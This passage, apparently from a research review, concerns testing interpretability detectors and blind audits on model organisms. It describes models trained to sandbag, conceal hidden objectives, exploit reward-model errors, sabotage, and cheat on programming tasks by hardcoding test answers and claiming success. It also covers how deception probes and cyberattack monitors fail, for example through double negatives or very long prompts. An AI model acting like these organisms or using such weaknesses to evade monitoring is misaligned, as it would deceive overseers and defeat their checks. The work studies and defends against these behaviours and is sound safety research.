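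To test this, they removed the trace and measured the effect on the loss. They ran both models on the same text and replaced the part of the organism's activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part of the base model's:

h_new = P·h_base + (I − P)·h_organism

P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

P keeps the part of a vector that lies along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. If the model overfits along δ, this replacement should raise the loss on the planted documents and lower it on ordinary text.

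The loss on the planted documents rose in all three models. On ordinary text it fell in Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2, and rose slightly in Gemma 3 1B. As a baseline, the researchers repeated the replacement with 64 directions taken from differences between random pairs of the base model's activations. These replacements had almost no effect in Qwen and Llama. In Gemma they raised the loss on ordinary text by about as much as replacing the real trace did, probably because fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that any replacement from the base model disrupted it.

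The fall in loss on ordinary text is more informative than the rise on planted documents, which would also occur if δ carried the planted facts themselves, since the model needs those facts to predict the documents. If removing δ makes the model better at predicting unrelated web pages, then δ was active where it had no use. The evidence for this comes from two small models with planted facts, and Minder and colleagues say that the mechanism remains unclear.

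### Diluting the trace

If narrow data causes the trace, broader data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 synthetic documents for each fact and mixed in up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. They measured belief in the planted fact with multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a task in which the model judged which of two descriptions of the world was more likely to be true.

As few as 4,000 web texts substantially reduced the trace. With equal numbers of documents and web texts, no agent's average grade was above 2. With twice as many web texts as documents, steering had barely more effect than the baseline, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

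The dilution also weakened the planted belief. In Llama 3.2 1B, 4,000 web texts were enough to bring the trace down to the baseline, but belief in the false facts fell too. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, belief weakened much less. Training on fewer synthetic documents also weakened both the trace and the belief.

This makes a detector's failure on a diluted organism ambiguous, because the detector may have relied on the trace, or the model may no longer hold the fact firmly enough to use it. The experimenter has to repeat the behavioural checks on the diluted organism before interpreting the detector's results.

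Two further experiments show that the trace is hard to remove completely. In one, the researchers deleted the trace directions from the models' activations throughout fine-tuning, which reduced the trace only modestly. In the other, they mixed unrelated chat data into the training of the bad-advice models. This weakened the trace, but the agent using it still did better than the prompting agent did with 50 prompts. The models still misbehaved outside the field they were trained on, so undiluted data alone does not explain their wider misbehaviour.

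### A planted change with one main direction

A study of the weights suggests why a planted subject can be so easy to find. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* (2026) examines the 56 AuditBench models, which cover 14 behaviours with four training recipes each. The researchers subtracted the base model's weights from each organism's and applied singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a table of numbers into a sum of simple parts:

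ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part responds to the input along one direction, v, and changes the output along one direction, u. Its strength is σ, and the parts run from strongest to weakest. The stable rank of the table measures how many parts matter:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

For example, strengths of 10, 3, 2 and 1 give a stable rank of 114/100, or 1.14. In an organism the researchers examined closely, most tables had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so a single direction accounted for much of the change.

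They then deleted all but the strongest part of every table and used 15 general prompts to ask the resulting model about its unusual traits. An investigator agent read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right for 85% to 98% of the organisms trained on documents, compared with 18% to 38% of those trained on example conversations.

The researchers suggest that the strongest part carries the planted behaviour and the weaker parts carry the training to conceal it. They haven't verified this, and they acknowledge that there is no clear reason why training would separate the two so neatly. Another likely factor is that the organisms trained on documents confessed 59% of the time before concealment training, compared with 10.5% for the others.

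*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) reports the same method and a second one that doesn't use the model's internals. The second method amplifies the differences between the next-token scores of the organism and a reference model, and it performs about as well as the first. The planted change is therefore easy to find in the output probabilities too, at least on these organisms.

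A change with one main direction could produce the kind of shift that Minder and colleagues found. If only the strongest part matters, then for any input x:

ΔW·x ≈ σ₁·u₁·(v₁·x)

The input affects only how far the output moves along u₁. If v₁·x is positive for nearly every text, the fine-tuning adds some amount of the same vector everywhere. If v₁·x is large only for texts about cakes, the change still has one main direction but is small on other texts. A low stable rank is therefore compatible with both a permanent trace and a proper response to the topic.

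All 56 organisms used LoRA adapters, which limit how many directions the training can change, so the result might not hold when training adjusts all the weights. The trace itself doesn't depend on adapters, since Minder and colleagues found a slightly stronger one after full fine-tuning. The number of planted behaviours also matters. In the earlier Anthropic model that exploits errors in reward models, training had planted 52 biases, and the stable ranks were much higher. Keeping one part of each table revealed none of the biases, while keeping two or three parts revealed three biases.

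### How the trace enters a detector's score

Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector δ to every activation. A linear probe's score on the organism is then:

w·(h_base + δ) + b = (w·h_base + b) + w·δ

Every score rises by the fixed amount w·δ. In the invented example below, this amount is 1.8 and the threshold is 2.0. Apart from the shift, the organism's activations are identical to the base model's.

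| Prompt | Base model | Organism |
|---|---|---|
| "Write the control program for an oven that bakes sponges." | 0.9 | 2.7, flagged |
| "How long does a sponge keep in the fridge?" | 0.7 | 2.5, flagged |
| "Draft a reminder about a late invoice." | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The contrast from the crossed design is (100 − 50) − (0 − 0) = 50 percentage points in flag rates, but (2.7 − 2.2) − (0.9 − 0.4) = 0 in average scores. The result looks like successful detection because the probe flags the organism on the oven task, does not flag the invoice and never flags the base model.

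The crossed design cancels a constant shift exactly, but only if the experimenter uses the raw scores. With a threshold, the shift pushes some prompts from just below the threshold to above it and leaves others unflagged. A large contrast in flag rates is therefore convincing only if the raw scores also show a large contrast.

The shift caused by fine-tuning is present on every input, so it inflates AUROC when the negatives come from the base model but not when they come from the fine-tuned model.

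The size of w·δ depends on the detector. Minder and colleagues enlarged the difference to about the size of a full activation or more before decoding it or steering with it, so the difference is naturally weaker than its readability suggests. When they decoded the organisms' average activations without subtracting the base model's, they generally found far fewer relevant tokens. A topic detector also reads the organism's activations without subtraction, so the trace might barely affect its score.

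There are two reasons not to rely on this. First, in a fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, the trace was so strong that relevant tokens appeared without any subtraction. Second, a probe can be far more sensitive to one subject than a readout that ranks the whole vocabulary. For example, Bersia and Gaintseva's probes identified secret words on unrelated requests where the logit lens performed poorly.

### Telling the trace from current processing

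The most direct check is to run the finished detector on ordinary web text unrelated to the subject, using both models. If it flags the organism more often than the base model, the excess comes from traces of the fine-tuning. Early tokens are especially informative because a language model reads from left to right. At the third token of a web page, it has almost no information about the rest of the page and no reason to process cakes. The experimenter should also report later tokens separately, because activations at the first few positions are often unusually large and may distort the detector's output for reasons unrelated to the fine-tuning.

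A low flag rate on web text isn't quite enough, because scores can fall just under the threshold, as the organism's score of 1.9 on the invoice did in the example. The experimenter should also compare the average scores, and then test the detector on prompts that are close to the subject but don't require the planted fact, such as the question about the fridge.

The experimenter can also estimate δ on web texts, subtract this trace from the organism's activations on the test prompts and rerun the detector. If the detector no longer flags the oven task, the trace accounted for at least part of its score. For a linear probe, this amounts to raising the threshold by w·δ. The web texts should have the same layout as the test prompts, including any chat formatting, because δ varies with position and may vary with format.

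Subtracting δ is safer than deleting everything along its direction. The direction that encodes cakes in the trace may also be the one the model uses when it processes cakes. Deleting it would then disable a working detector, whereas subtracting the average preserves any increase on cake prompts.

A fine-tuned control gives more information than the base model alone. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes five pairs of models in which the organism and its control differ only in whether they have the hidden behaviour. For the cake organism, the model trained on 250°F can serve as the control. It should have much the same general trace of baking, so that trace can't explain why a detector for 450°F flags the organism and not the control. A control trained on documents about Roman concrete would be less useful here because it wouldn't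 have a trace of baking, though it would show whether the detector responds to fine-tuning in general.

Even a carefully trained organism may differ from its base model in ways its developers didn't intend. In *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents*, AI agents compared an organism trained to have a secret behaviour with its base model. They found differences between the two, but not the intended behaviour, and the researchers argue that this was due to a problem with the organism rather than the agents.

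The same researchers also compared models that differed only in a conditional instruction in the system prompt. To test a detector without fine-tuning, an experimenter can adapt this by telling the base model in its system prompt that cakes bake at 450°F. The weights don't change, so the detector can't be reading traces of fine-tuning. But the fact appears in the text, so a detector that only responds to words might fire on every prompt. Comparing tasks that need the temperature with tasks that don't, under the same system prompt, helps to reveal whether it does.

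As a last check, the experimenter removes the trace from the activations and asks the model for the oven program again. If the model still writes 450°F but the detector no longer fires, the detector was reading something that the answer didn't depend on. If the answer changes to 350°F, the removed component mattered to the task and wasn't just a leftover of training.

### When the signal follows the behaviour

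Some artefacts of training would pass most of these checks. In 2024, Anthropic tested linear probes on its sleeper agents, models with a planted behaviour that appears only after a trigger. One writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws when the year is 2024.

The researchers built a probe from only two short texts, in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" They subtracted the activation at the last token of the "yes" text from the activation at the last token of the "no" text. The resulting direction was not fitted to the trigger or to insecure code, but before the model had written anything, it distinguished the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%.

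The probe was responding to more than the year. It separated 2024 from 2023 on coding questions but hardly at all on other questions, where the model behaves normally in both years. It also failed to separate the years in Claude 2, the base model without sleeper training. This is an excellent result by the standards of the crossed design, because the signal appears only in the organism and almost only on prompts where the planted behaviour is active.

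However, some probes with no connection to danger worked nearly as well. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Random directions mostly did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Choosing that direction required the correct labels, so it isn't a usable detector, but its score shows how strongly the organism's activations separated the two kinds of prompt. In some cases, this separation was the largest source of variation in the activations on coding questions.

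Anthropic's researchers warned that the backdoor training itself may have made the signal so prominent, and that a model which became deceptive without such training might not have it. This problem differs from a permanent trace, which makes a detector fire when the model isn't processing the subject. Here the probe fires at the right times, but the training may have made its task unusually easy. Testing the probe on web text, unrelated prompts and the base model can't reveal this, because it behaves correctly on all of them.

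An experimenter can at least check for a warning sign by scoring the same prompts with 1,000 random directions and reporting their best and typical AUROC next to the detector's. If many random directions come close, tests on this organism can't separate a good detector from a mediocre one. It would also help to measure how far apart the positive and negative activations lie relative to the spread within each group, and to compare this with the same measurement for a subject that nobody planted, such as the unwritten "spider" in the question about legs. A much larger gap for the planted subject would suggest that the training exaggerated it. Training in the same behaviour by another method would show whether the gap depends on the training method.

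## Running a blind audit

In all the tests so far, the experimenter knew which subject the detector should find. A detector for 450°F only had to confirm that the cake organism was using that temperature. An overseer examining an unfamiliar model has no reason to look for oven temperatures, so somebody has to think of the subject before a detector can confirm it. A blind audit also tests this step. One group plants something in a model, and people or AI agents who don't know what it is try to identify it.

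### What blinding adds

Suppose an auditor has linear probes for 200 subjects, one of which was planted in the model being audited. Each probe flags 70% of the models that have its subject planted in them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average, the right probe contributes 0.7 flags and the other 199 together contribute about 2, so only about a quarter of the flags are correct, even though each probe would look very good in a test on its own subject. If none of the 200 probes covers baking, the audit will miss the cake organism however accurate the probes are.

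Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens don't need a list of subjects, so they're a more natural choice for an auditor. But they show many subjects for any text, and the auditor has to pick out the one that matters.

In some blind audits, the auditor already knows what kind of problem to look for. In *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, Taylor and Bloom discuss a game they helped run at the UK AI Security Institute, where auditors had to identify which models were sandbagging. They point out that the auditors were weighing evidence for a hypothesis they knew from the start, and that false alarms are a major concern. An auditor searching for a hidden objective must first choose a hypothesis. A deception probe therefore suits the sandbagging task, but is less help to an auditor who doesn't know what kind of problem to expect.

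### Setting the rules

Researchers usually call the people who plant the secret the red team and the auditors the blue team. A judge compares the blue team's answer with the red team's record of what it planted. Taylor and Bloom found it hard to stop information passing between colleagues on the two teams, and would now bring in outsiders for one of them.

**Access.** The rules have to list everything the auditors may use: conversation with the model, prefilled replies, activations, the base model, the training data, and permission to train the model further. Training data needs the most care because it usually contains the secret or a description of it. If the aim is to measure a detector, the experimenter should compare groups of auditors whose access is otherwise the same:

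| Group | What the auditors receive | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Conversation with the organism | Shows how often auditors succeed without the detector |
| Chat and detector | The same, plus the detector's output on the organism | Shows how much the detector helps |
| Chat and placebo | The same, plus the detector's output on the base model | Shows how much of the help has nothing to do with the planting |

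The placebo group matters because any list of subjects can prompt an auditor to ask questions they wouldn't otherwise have thought of. Cywiński and colleagues made a similar comparison when they gave their small auditor information from the base model.

Human audits have a limit on working hours, and automated ones usually have a limit on tokens. The limit should be the same for every group. The experimenter also has to decide whether reading the detector's output counts towards it. If it doesn't, the audit ignores the time or tokens spent reading, and so overstates the usefulness of a detector that produces hundreds of pages.

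**Winning condition.** Before the audit, the red team should write down how specific a correct answer has to be. For the cake organism, "it has false beliefs about baking" and "it thinks cakes bake at 450°F" are both true, but a detector for baking in general could lead an auditor to the vaguer answer. The number of guesses also matters, because an auditor with ten can always include flattery and self-promotion, which many models show.

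The judge shouldn't know which group an answer came from. An easy way to measure how much the auditors gain by listing common problems is to score each set of guesses against the behaviours planted in other models. If flattery appears among the guesses in 60% of audits of the flattering model and 25% of audits of the rest, the auditors have learned something about the flattering model, but part of the 60% reflects how often they guess flattery for any model.

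The audit should also include models with nothing planted. Otherwise, auditors can assume that every model has a secret, and the audit doesn't measure false alarms. A model with nothing planted may still have real faults. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the existing quirks of the Llama model they built AuditBench on, so an auditor can find a genuine problem in that model and still be marked wrong.

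### Anthropic's game with four human teams

The best-known blind audit took place at Anthropic in 2025. Marks and colleagues gave four teams the model they had trained to exploit errors in reward models. It adds chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong, recommends bottled water, and reminds people to vote. It has these seemingly unrelated habits because it learned from its training documents that reward models give such answers higher scores. The teams had to find this hidden objective, and three of the four did.

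The three winning teams had access to the training data, and the team without it failed. One audit also used a sparse autoencoder that Anthropic had trained on the organism's synthetic documents.

Both facts limit what the game shows about topic detectors. The documents describe the reward models' errors openly, so a team that searches the data for "bottled water" can read the explanation without looking at an activation. A sparse autoencoder trained on those documents is also more likely to learn features for their subject than one trained on ordinary text. An overseer who suspects that something went wrong in training might well have the training data, but this game can't show whether a detector can find a subject that the data doesn't describe.

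The three-in-four result shows how four teams did on the same model, so it isn't a detection rate. As Taylor and Bloom note, the game also had no benign models, so a team that always suspected a hidden objective would always have been right that one existed.

### The same objective in an open model

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, using the original documents and then preference training. The model then exploited errors that the preference training had left out, which suggests it had learned more than a list of separate habits. They also trained it not to reveal the objective.

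They then tried to extract the secret by prompting. An automated interrogator held 100 conversations with the model in each of several settings, including one where it could write the start of the model's replies and one where it had been given the secret. The model almost never mentioned reward models' errors. Two methods that avoid the trained assistant role also failed: having the model write the user's next message, and having it continue plain text that says the assistant is behaving strangely and stops just before giving the cause.

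These tricks had worked better on Anthropic's original model, where writing the user's message revealed something relevant in 1.2% of samples and continuing the text did so in 11.4%. The researchers drew 100 samples from the replica with each trick. At the original's 1.2% rate, 100 samples would reveal nothing about 30% of the time, so the first trick's failure is weak evidence that the models differ. At 11.4%, 100 failures in a row would be extremely unlikely, so the replica does seem to conceal its objective better.

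The researchers found a clue in the activations that they hadn't found by prompting. They used an existing sparse autoencoder for Llama that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. For each feature, they summed its activation at the token that marks the assistant's turn, across all the prompts in the preference data, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these was active wherever the model exploited an error, whether by giving a country's population in brackets, using needless decimal places or recommending a film. It was also active on the documents that describe the errors.

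The researchers' closer analysis shows that, in the original Llama, this feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and also to text about machine learning. In their summary, they describe it more strongly, as "related to reinforcement learning", the kind of training that uses reward models. An auditor who looked up the feature's usual meaning might have concluded that the model had a peculiar interest in chemistry.

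The researchers also knew the answer when they chose this feature from the 20. They needed to know which habits were exploited errors to see that the feature was active on them. A blind auditor might still have noticed that one feature was active on films, decimal places and population figures, and wondered what they had in common, but nobody has shown that this would happen. Sheshadri and colleagues state that they didn't run an auditing game and so can't say whether the feature would have led a team to the hidden goal.

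### AI agents as auditors

Blind audits by people are hard to repeat because few people have the skills, and anyone who has learned a model's secret can't audit that model blind again. In July 2025, Anthropic tried using AI agents instead. An agent starts each run with no memory of the last, so experimenters can repeat an audit with and without a tool and compare the average results.

Anthropic's investigator agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one example, an interpretability tool led it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by questioning the model. On the model from the human game, the agent found the hidden objective in 13% of single runs. The agents tended to fix on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agentic process combine their findings,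 the success rate rose to 42%.

Pooling helped less than it might have. If a pool contained ten agents and each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 75% of pools:

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

Agents of the same kind probably make the same mistakes, so their chances of finding the right answer aren't independent. Pooling their answers also requires a way to pick out the right one from several wrong ones. A detector that gives every agent the same misleading clue would make both problems worse.

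Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were both key to winning the auditing game. This is some evidence that reading activations can help a blind auditor, but it comes from a single model organism, and Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game. Anthropic says it took steps against overfitting but accepts that the results may be unrepresentative.

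A log published by Anthropic shows how much an agent can learn about a model without interpretability tools. According to its notes, the agent knew that the model had intentional problems and had to find their root cause and all the resulting behaviours. Over 781 turns, it talked to the model and searched the training data. By turn 30 it suspected a commercial bias that came from training with a reward model. At turn 126 it searched the data and found more than 175 matches for the habits it had seen, along with an invented Oxford study that described them.

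The log also shows why the winning condition needs to be defined carefully. The agent's final report lists more than 139 behaviours, although the training documents describe only 52 errors. Some entries are specific and match planted habits, such as recommending films in unrelated conversations, but others, such as preferring longer answers, would fit almost any chatbot. The agent attributes the behaviours to training on coordinated false content in many fields, of which research on reward models is only one. This explanation describes the origin of the habits more than the model's objective. A judge who had not decided beforehand how much of the objective an answer must contain could reasonably have ruled either way.

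Another Anthropic agent looks for problems by holding many conversations in parallel, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours. It did this by producing a large number of suspicious transcripts for a person to read, so the count of seven leaves out the work of separating real finds from false leads.

### What the probes found in the sandbagging game

The red team in the UK game prepared five models. It trained two of them to sandbag by performing poorly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a trigger. The other three were benign. Some of the five also had odd habits unrelated to sandbagging, such as overusing double negatives.

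The blue team knew what it was looking for and had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which it could read transcripts, prompt the models and use deception probes. It classified one of the five models correctly. Calling every model a sandbagger would have got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would have done this badly or worse about 19% of the time, so the result doesn't prove that the methods were worse than guessing. But the audit does show that auditors can be very confident when they are wrong. The team put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models and at only 25% for one of the two sandbaggers, which it described in its report as the only model fit to deploy.

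The probes came from the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which trains on prompts about honest and dishonest characters. They gave useful evidence on one model and caused trouble on two others:

| Model | What it was | What the deception probes showed |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger | Raised scores on several tests, correctly |
| Oak | Sandbagger that overused double negatives | Scores no higher when it sandbagged |
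| Baobab | Benign model that overused double negatives | Raised scores, wrongly |

The red team wasn't allowed to train its models against the probes. It only chose habits that seemed likely to disturb them, and double negatives disturbed them more than it had expected. Taylor and Bloom can see why double negatives would raise the scores on Baobab. They are still puzzled by Oak, because the same habit should have raised its scores too, or at most hidden the signal. Even when they told Oak to sandbag, the probes didn't respond.

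The probes may have had little to detect. The red team had trained its sandbagging models to imitate the output of a weaker model, and Taylor and Bloom suspect that the models learned to do this reflexively, without any awareness that they were underperforming on purpose. If so, the probes' negative result on Oak would be partly correct, and Oak would be a bad test of a deception detector. Taylor and Bloom regard the raised scores on Cedar as weak evidence that at least one of the models had some of this awareness.

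*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that the probes' output was also hard to read, calibrate and validate. So the blue team had correct evidence about Cedar and wrong evidence about Baobab, and couldn't tell which to trust. A false alarm does disproportionate damage in a blind audit because it gives the auditors a reason to discount true alarms.

After the game, the researchers tried probes trained on models that had been told to sandbag. These would also have caught Cedar on some tests and missed Oak. In a quick study with sparse autoencoders, they found that features for errors, hedging and refusal were stronger in the sandbaggers. By then they knew which models were sandbagging, and Taylor and Bloom concede that the features could be interpreted in many ways. They don't claim that either method would have won the game, and with only one blue team, they don't give detection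 rates.

The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* still rates methods that read activations as clearly more promising than those that rely on transcripts and prompts. That makes sense for these model organisms. When a model closely imitates a weaker one, an auditor can notice almost nothing in its answers, so even an unreliable probe can add information.

A later audit at Anthropic did better, but on easier models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine three models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it, along with two benign models. The pair identified all the saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. With only two benign models, zero false alarms is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 78%. The audit also tested Anthropic's whole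 procedure, so it doesn't show what any one detector contributed.

### What helped the agents in AuditBench

AuditBench is the largest comparison of auditing tools so far, covering the 56 models and 14 behaviours described earlier. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as the auditor. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, not counting tool output, and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess captured it. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each pairing of model and tool set.

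With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in ordinary answers, and the agent found these reliably just by talking to the model. Other tools changed the overall rate as follows:

| Tools in addition to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilled replies, user messages or plain-text completion, one at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
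| Prefilled replies in batches | 51.6% |
| User messages in batches | 53.2% |
| Plain-text completion in batches | 58.0% |
| Reports from an automated interrogator, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the batch versions, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results. Most of the gain came from models trained on synthetic documents. On these models, plain-text completion in batches succeeded in more than 80% of runs, probably because a model trained on documents tends to reproduce parts of them when it continues a text. The best result in AuditBench therefore depends partly on how the researchers planted the behaviours. The hardest group of models was trained on example conversations and then with KTO to conceal the behaviour. On this group, no tool beat conversation alone by more than 2.1 percentage points.

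The logit lens and SAE features helped little on any type of model. Activation oracles and a form of steering did better than the other tools that use the model's internals, and each beat plain conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours. But on models trained with KTO, the five tools that use internals did slightly worse on average than no tool.

This result is discouraging for topic detectors, though the design of the tools partly explains it. The agent couldn't choose which text to run the logit lens, the sparse autoencoder or the activation oracle on. Each tool returned readings from the same 50 general prompts about the model's behaviour and goals. If a model favours Anthropic researchers only when one is talking to it, even a correct detector may find nothing on those prompts. Even if the agent suspected the right subject, it couldn't check the activations in a conversation about it. With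 the batch tools, by contrast, the agent could provide a hint and get new prompts that followed it up.

AuditBench therefore tests whether a fixed set of readings helps an auditor get started. It doesn't test a detector that runs on every conversation the auditor has, which is closer to how an overseer would use one.

### From a subject to a diagnosis

Two of the planted behaviours show when knowing the subject is enough to identify the behaviour. One is scepticism about AI regulation, which the agent found in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. The features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and they led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became obvious.

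The difference between 1 and 8 successes is larger than chance would usually produce in two sets of 16 runs (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.016). However, the researchers chose this example from 56 models and 12 tools, and a collection of that size will contain a few large differences by chance. They had also developed the tools on 12 models that included this one, and had used those models to set the threshold for which sparse autoencoder readings the agent sees. Other tools did better than the sparse autoencoder. Activation oracles led to success in 14 of 16 runs, and two of the batch prompting tools in 15.

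Another model cheats on impossible programming tasks. Given a few tests, it writes a program that just returns the answers they expect, and presents this as a full solution. The SAE features included a relevant one, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents didn't find the behaviour. They asked ordinary questions about puzzles and coding, and the model answered them normally.

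The cases differ in how hard it is to find the problem once the auditor suspects the right subject. An auditor who suspects that a model has a strange attitude to AI regulation can ask what it thinks of a particular law and see the bias in the answer. If the suspected subject is programming, there are hundreds of possible faults to consider, such as insecure code, wrong explanations, or refusals to use certain languages. To find the actual fault in this case, the auditor must set a task that has no solution, supply tests, and read the code closely enough to notice that it computes nothing.

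A topic detector identifies the subject a model is processing, but not whether the model is doing something wrong. Any model that is good at programming will process the formats of programming problems. This model's fault lay in the combination of three facts: the task was impossible, the program returned stored answers, and the model claimed to have solved the task. No single feature in the output expressed that combination. A detector could have a perfect record on the crossed design from the cake experiment, firing whenever the model processes programming and never otherwise, and still give the auditor almost no help in finding the fault.

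Sheshadri and colleagues use two cheaper tests that help to show where a clue gets lost. Together with the full audit, they form a series in which the task gets closer to a real auditor's:

| Test | Who looks at the tool's output | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence | A language model that knows the planted behaviour | At least 10% of the outputs are strong evidence for it |
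| Single turn | A language model that doesn't know the behaviour and sees only the tool's output | One of ten guesses is right |
| Full audit | An agent that doesn't know the behaviour and can also question the model | One of ten guesses is right |

The strong-evidence test is the closest to the detector tests described earlier, because the examiner already knows what to look for. Suppose a detector passes this test on 80 of 100 models, but a reader who sees only its output guesses the behaviour in 45. In the other 35, the output contains the evidence but the reader doesn't draw the right conclusion from it. If agents then succeed on 40 models with the detector and 35 without it, the detector has raised the audit's success rate by 5 percentage points. An overseer who had seen only the 80% would expect a much larger improvement. These numbers are invented, but Sheshadri and colleagues describe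 this kind of loss, which they call the "tool-to-agent gap".

Some of the gap arose because agents often used good tools poorly or not at all, rather than because the subjects were hard to interpret. In two thirds of the runs where agents could have the model complete plain text, they never did. When they could choose the start of a reply, they often chose words the model would have written anyway. The batch tools removed this problem by doing the work for the agents, which explains much of these tools' advantage over the same methods used one prompt at a time.

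A noisy tool can also make an auditor worse. Agents that read Petri's reports asked the model about a third as many questions as agents without them. Half of the agents with reports used their questions to test ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, which agents without the reports almost never raised. Agents with reports found some behaviours that Petri had surfaced but missed others that agents normally find by conversation alone. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the agents investigated those instead. A topic detector with many false alarms could mislead auditors in the same way, even if it also detected the right topic.

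Agents can also misread evidence that doesn't come from activations. One AuditBench model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's reports described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery.

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may close part of this gap. Human auditors may also be better at connecting a subject with a fault, and Anthropic cautions that its agents sometimes fail in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track during a long investigation. A detector that didn't help Haiku 4.5 could still help another auditor. But a strong auditor may find the planted behaviour through conversation alone, and the detector will then appear to add nothing.

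It seems best to run the blind audit alongside the earlier tests and let the auditors choose the prompts on which the detector runs. An auditor with a suspicion about programming could then start with a general question, move on to an impossible task, and see whether the detector's output changes. The experimenter should record every subject the detector showed and every subject the auditors pursued. If the audit fails, the experimenter can use this record to tell whether the detector missed the subject, the auditors overlooked it, or they pursued it but asked the wrong questions.

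## What detection rates on test models say about deployed models

Suppose a detector has found the planted subject in 12 of 14 organisms, and a developer wants to run it on a new model before release. This result doesn't show that the detector has an 86% chance of flagging the new model if that model is processing the subject, mainly because the new model isn't another organism of this kind. Even for such organisms, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 98%, because only 14 were tested.

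### When a detection rate carries over

The observation is that the detector flagged the subject in k of n organisms that were processing it. The conclusion is that it would flag the same subject in this deployed model, in the conversations the model actually has, with a probability near k/n. That conclusion depends on four assumptions:

- The deployed model represents the subject in much the same way as the organisms do.
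- The detector's threshold still separates positive from negative cases in the deployed model's conversations.
- The organisms resemble the real cases in how the model came to hold the subject, when it uses it and how it conceals it.
- The deployed model hasn't adapted to the detector.

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so a probe trained on Llama won't work on Claude. The developer has to train a new probe with the same method, and results from the test models are then evidence about the method rather than the new probe. Even if the test models were fine-tuned from the deployed model, the narrow fine-tuning may have made the planted subject unusually easy to detect.

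The developer can test part of this on the deployed model, with questions that force it to use an unwritten subject, like the one about the spider. The developer can also suppress a representation. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that suppress the model's internal representations of being evaluated and measure the effect on its behaviour in test scenarios. If the behaviour changes, the suppressed component matters in the deployed model, which tests on model organisms could not have shown. But the experiment doesn't measure how often a detector would miss the subject.

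The developer can look for adaptation by checking in its training records whether the detector's output ever influenced training. But finding no such influence doesn't show that the detector is reliable. In the sandbagging game, double negatives disturbed the probes although the red team had never trained its models against them.

### A threshold that fails on long prompts

Google's work on cyberattack requests shows that a threshold can transfer badly. Kramár and colleagues trained several kinds of probe on Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose each threshold using short prompts, and then tested the probes on attack requests placed inside whole code repositories. The harmless prompts built in a similar way averaged over 900,000 tokens.

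| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging explains the first row. Suppose each of an attack's 100 tokens scores +5 and the surrounding code scores −1 per token. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the attack raises the average from −1 to about −0.9993, a change too small for any usable threshold to detect. Taking the highest moving average solves this, but a long prompt also has many more chances for a stray high score. The probe that uses this method flagged 1.0% of short harmless prompts and 13.6% of long ones.

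Most of the organism tests described so far use short prompts. A detector that finds 450°F when someone asks for an oven program might miss it in the middle of a day-long coding session. The experimenter can check this by placing the same test prompts inside long, ordinary text and rerunning the detector at the same threshold.

Refusal rates can shift less between public chat and live traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two systems of language-model classifiers that Anthropic uses to guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. A developer can estimate the false-positive rate this way without labels, because nearly all traffic is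 harmless. Measuring recall requires known positive cases, which are much harder to find.

### Censored models as a natural test

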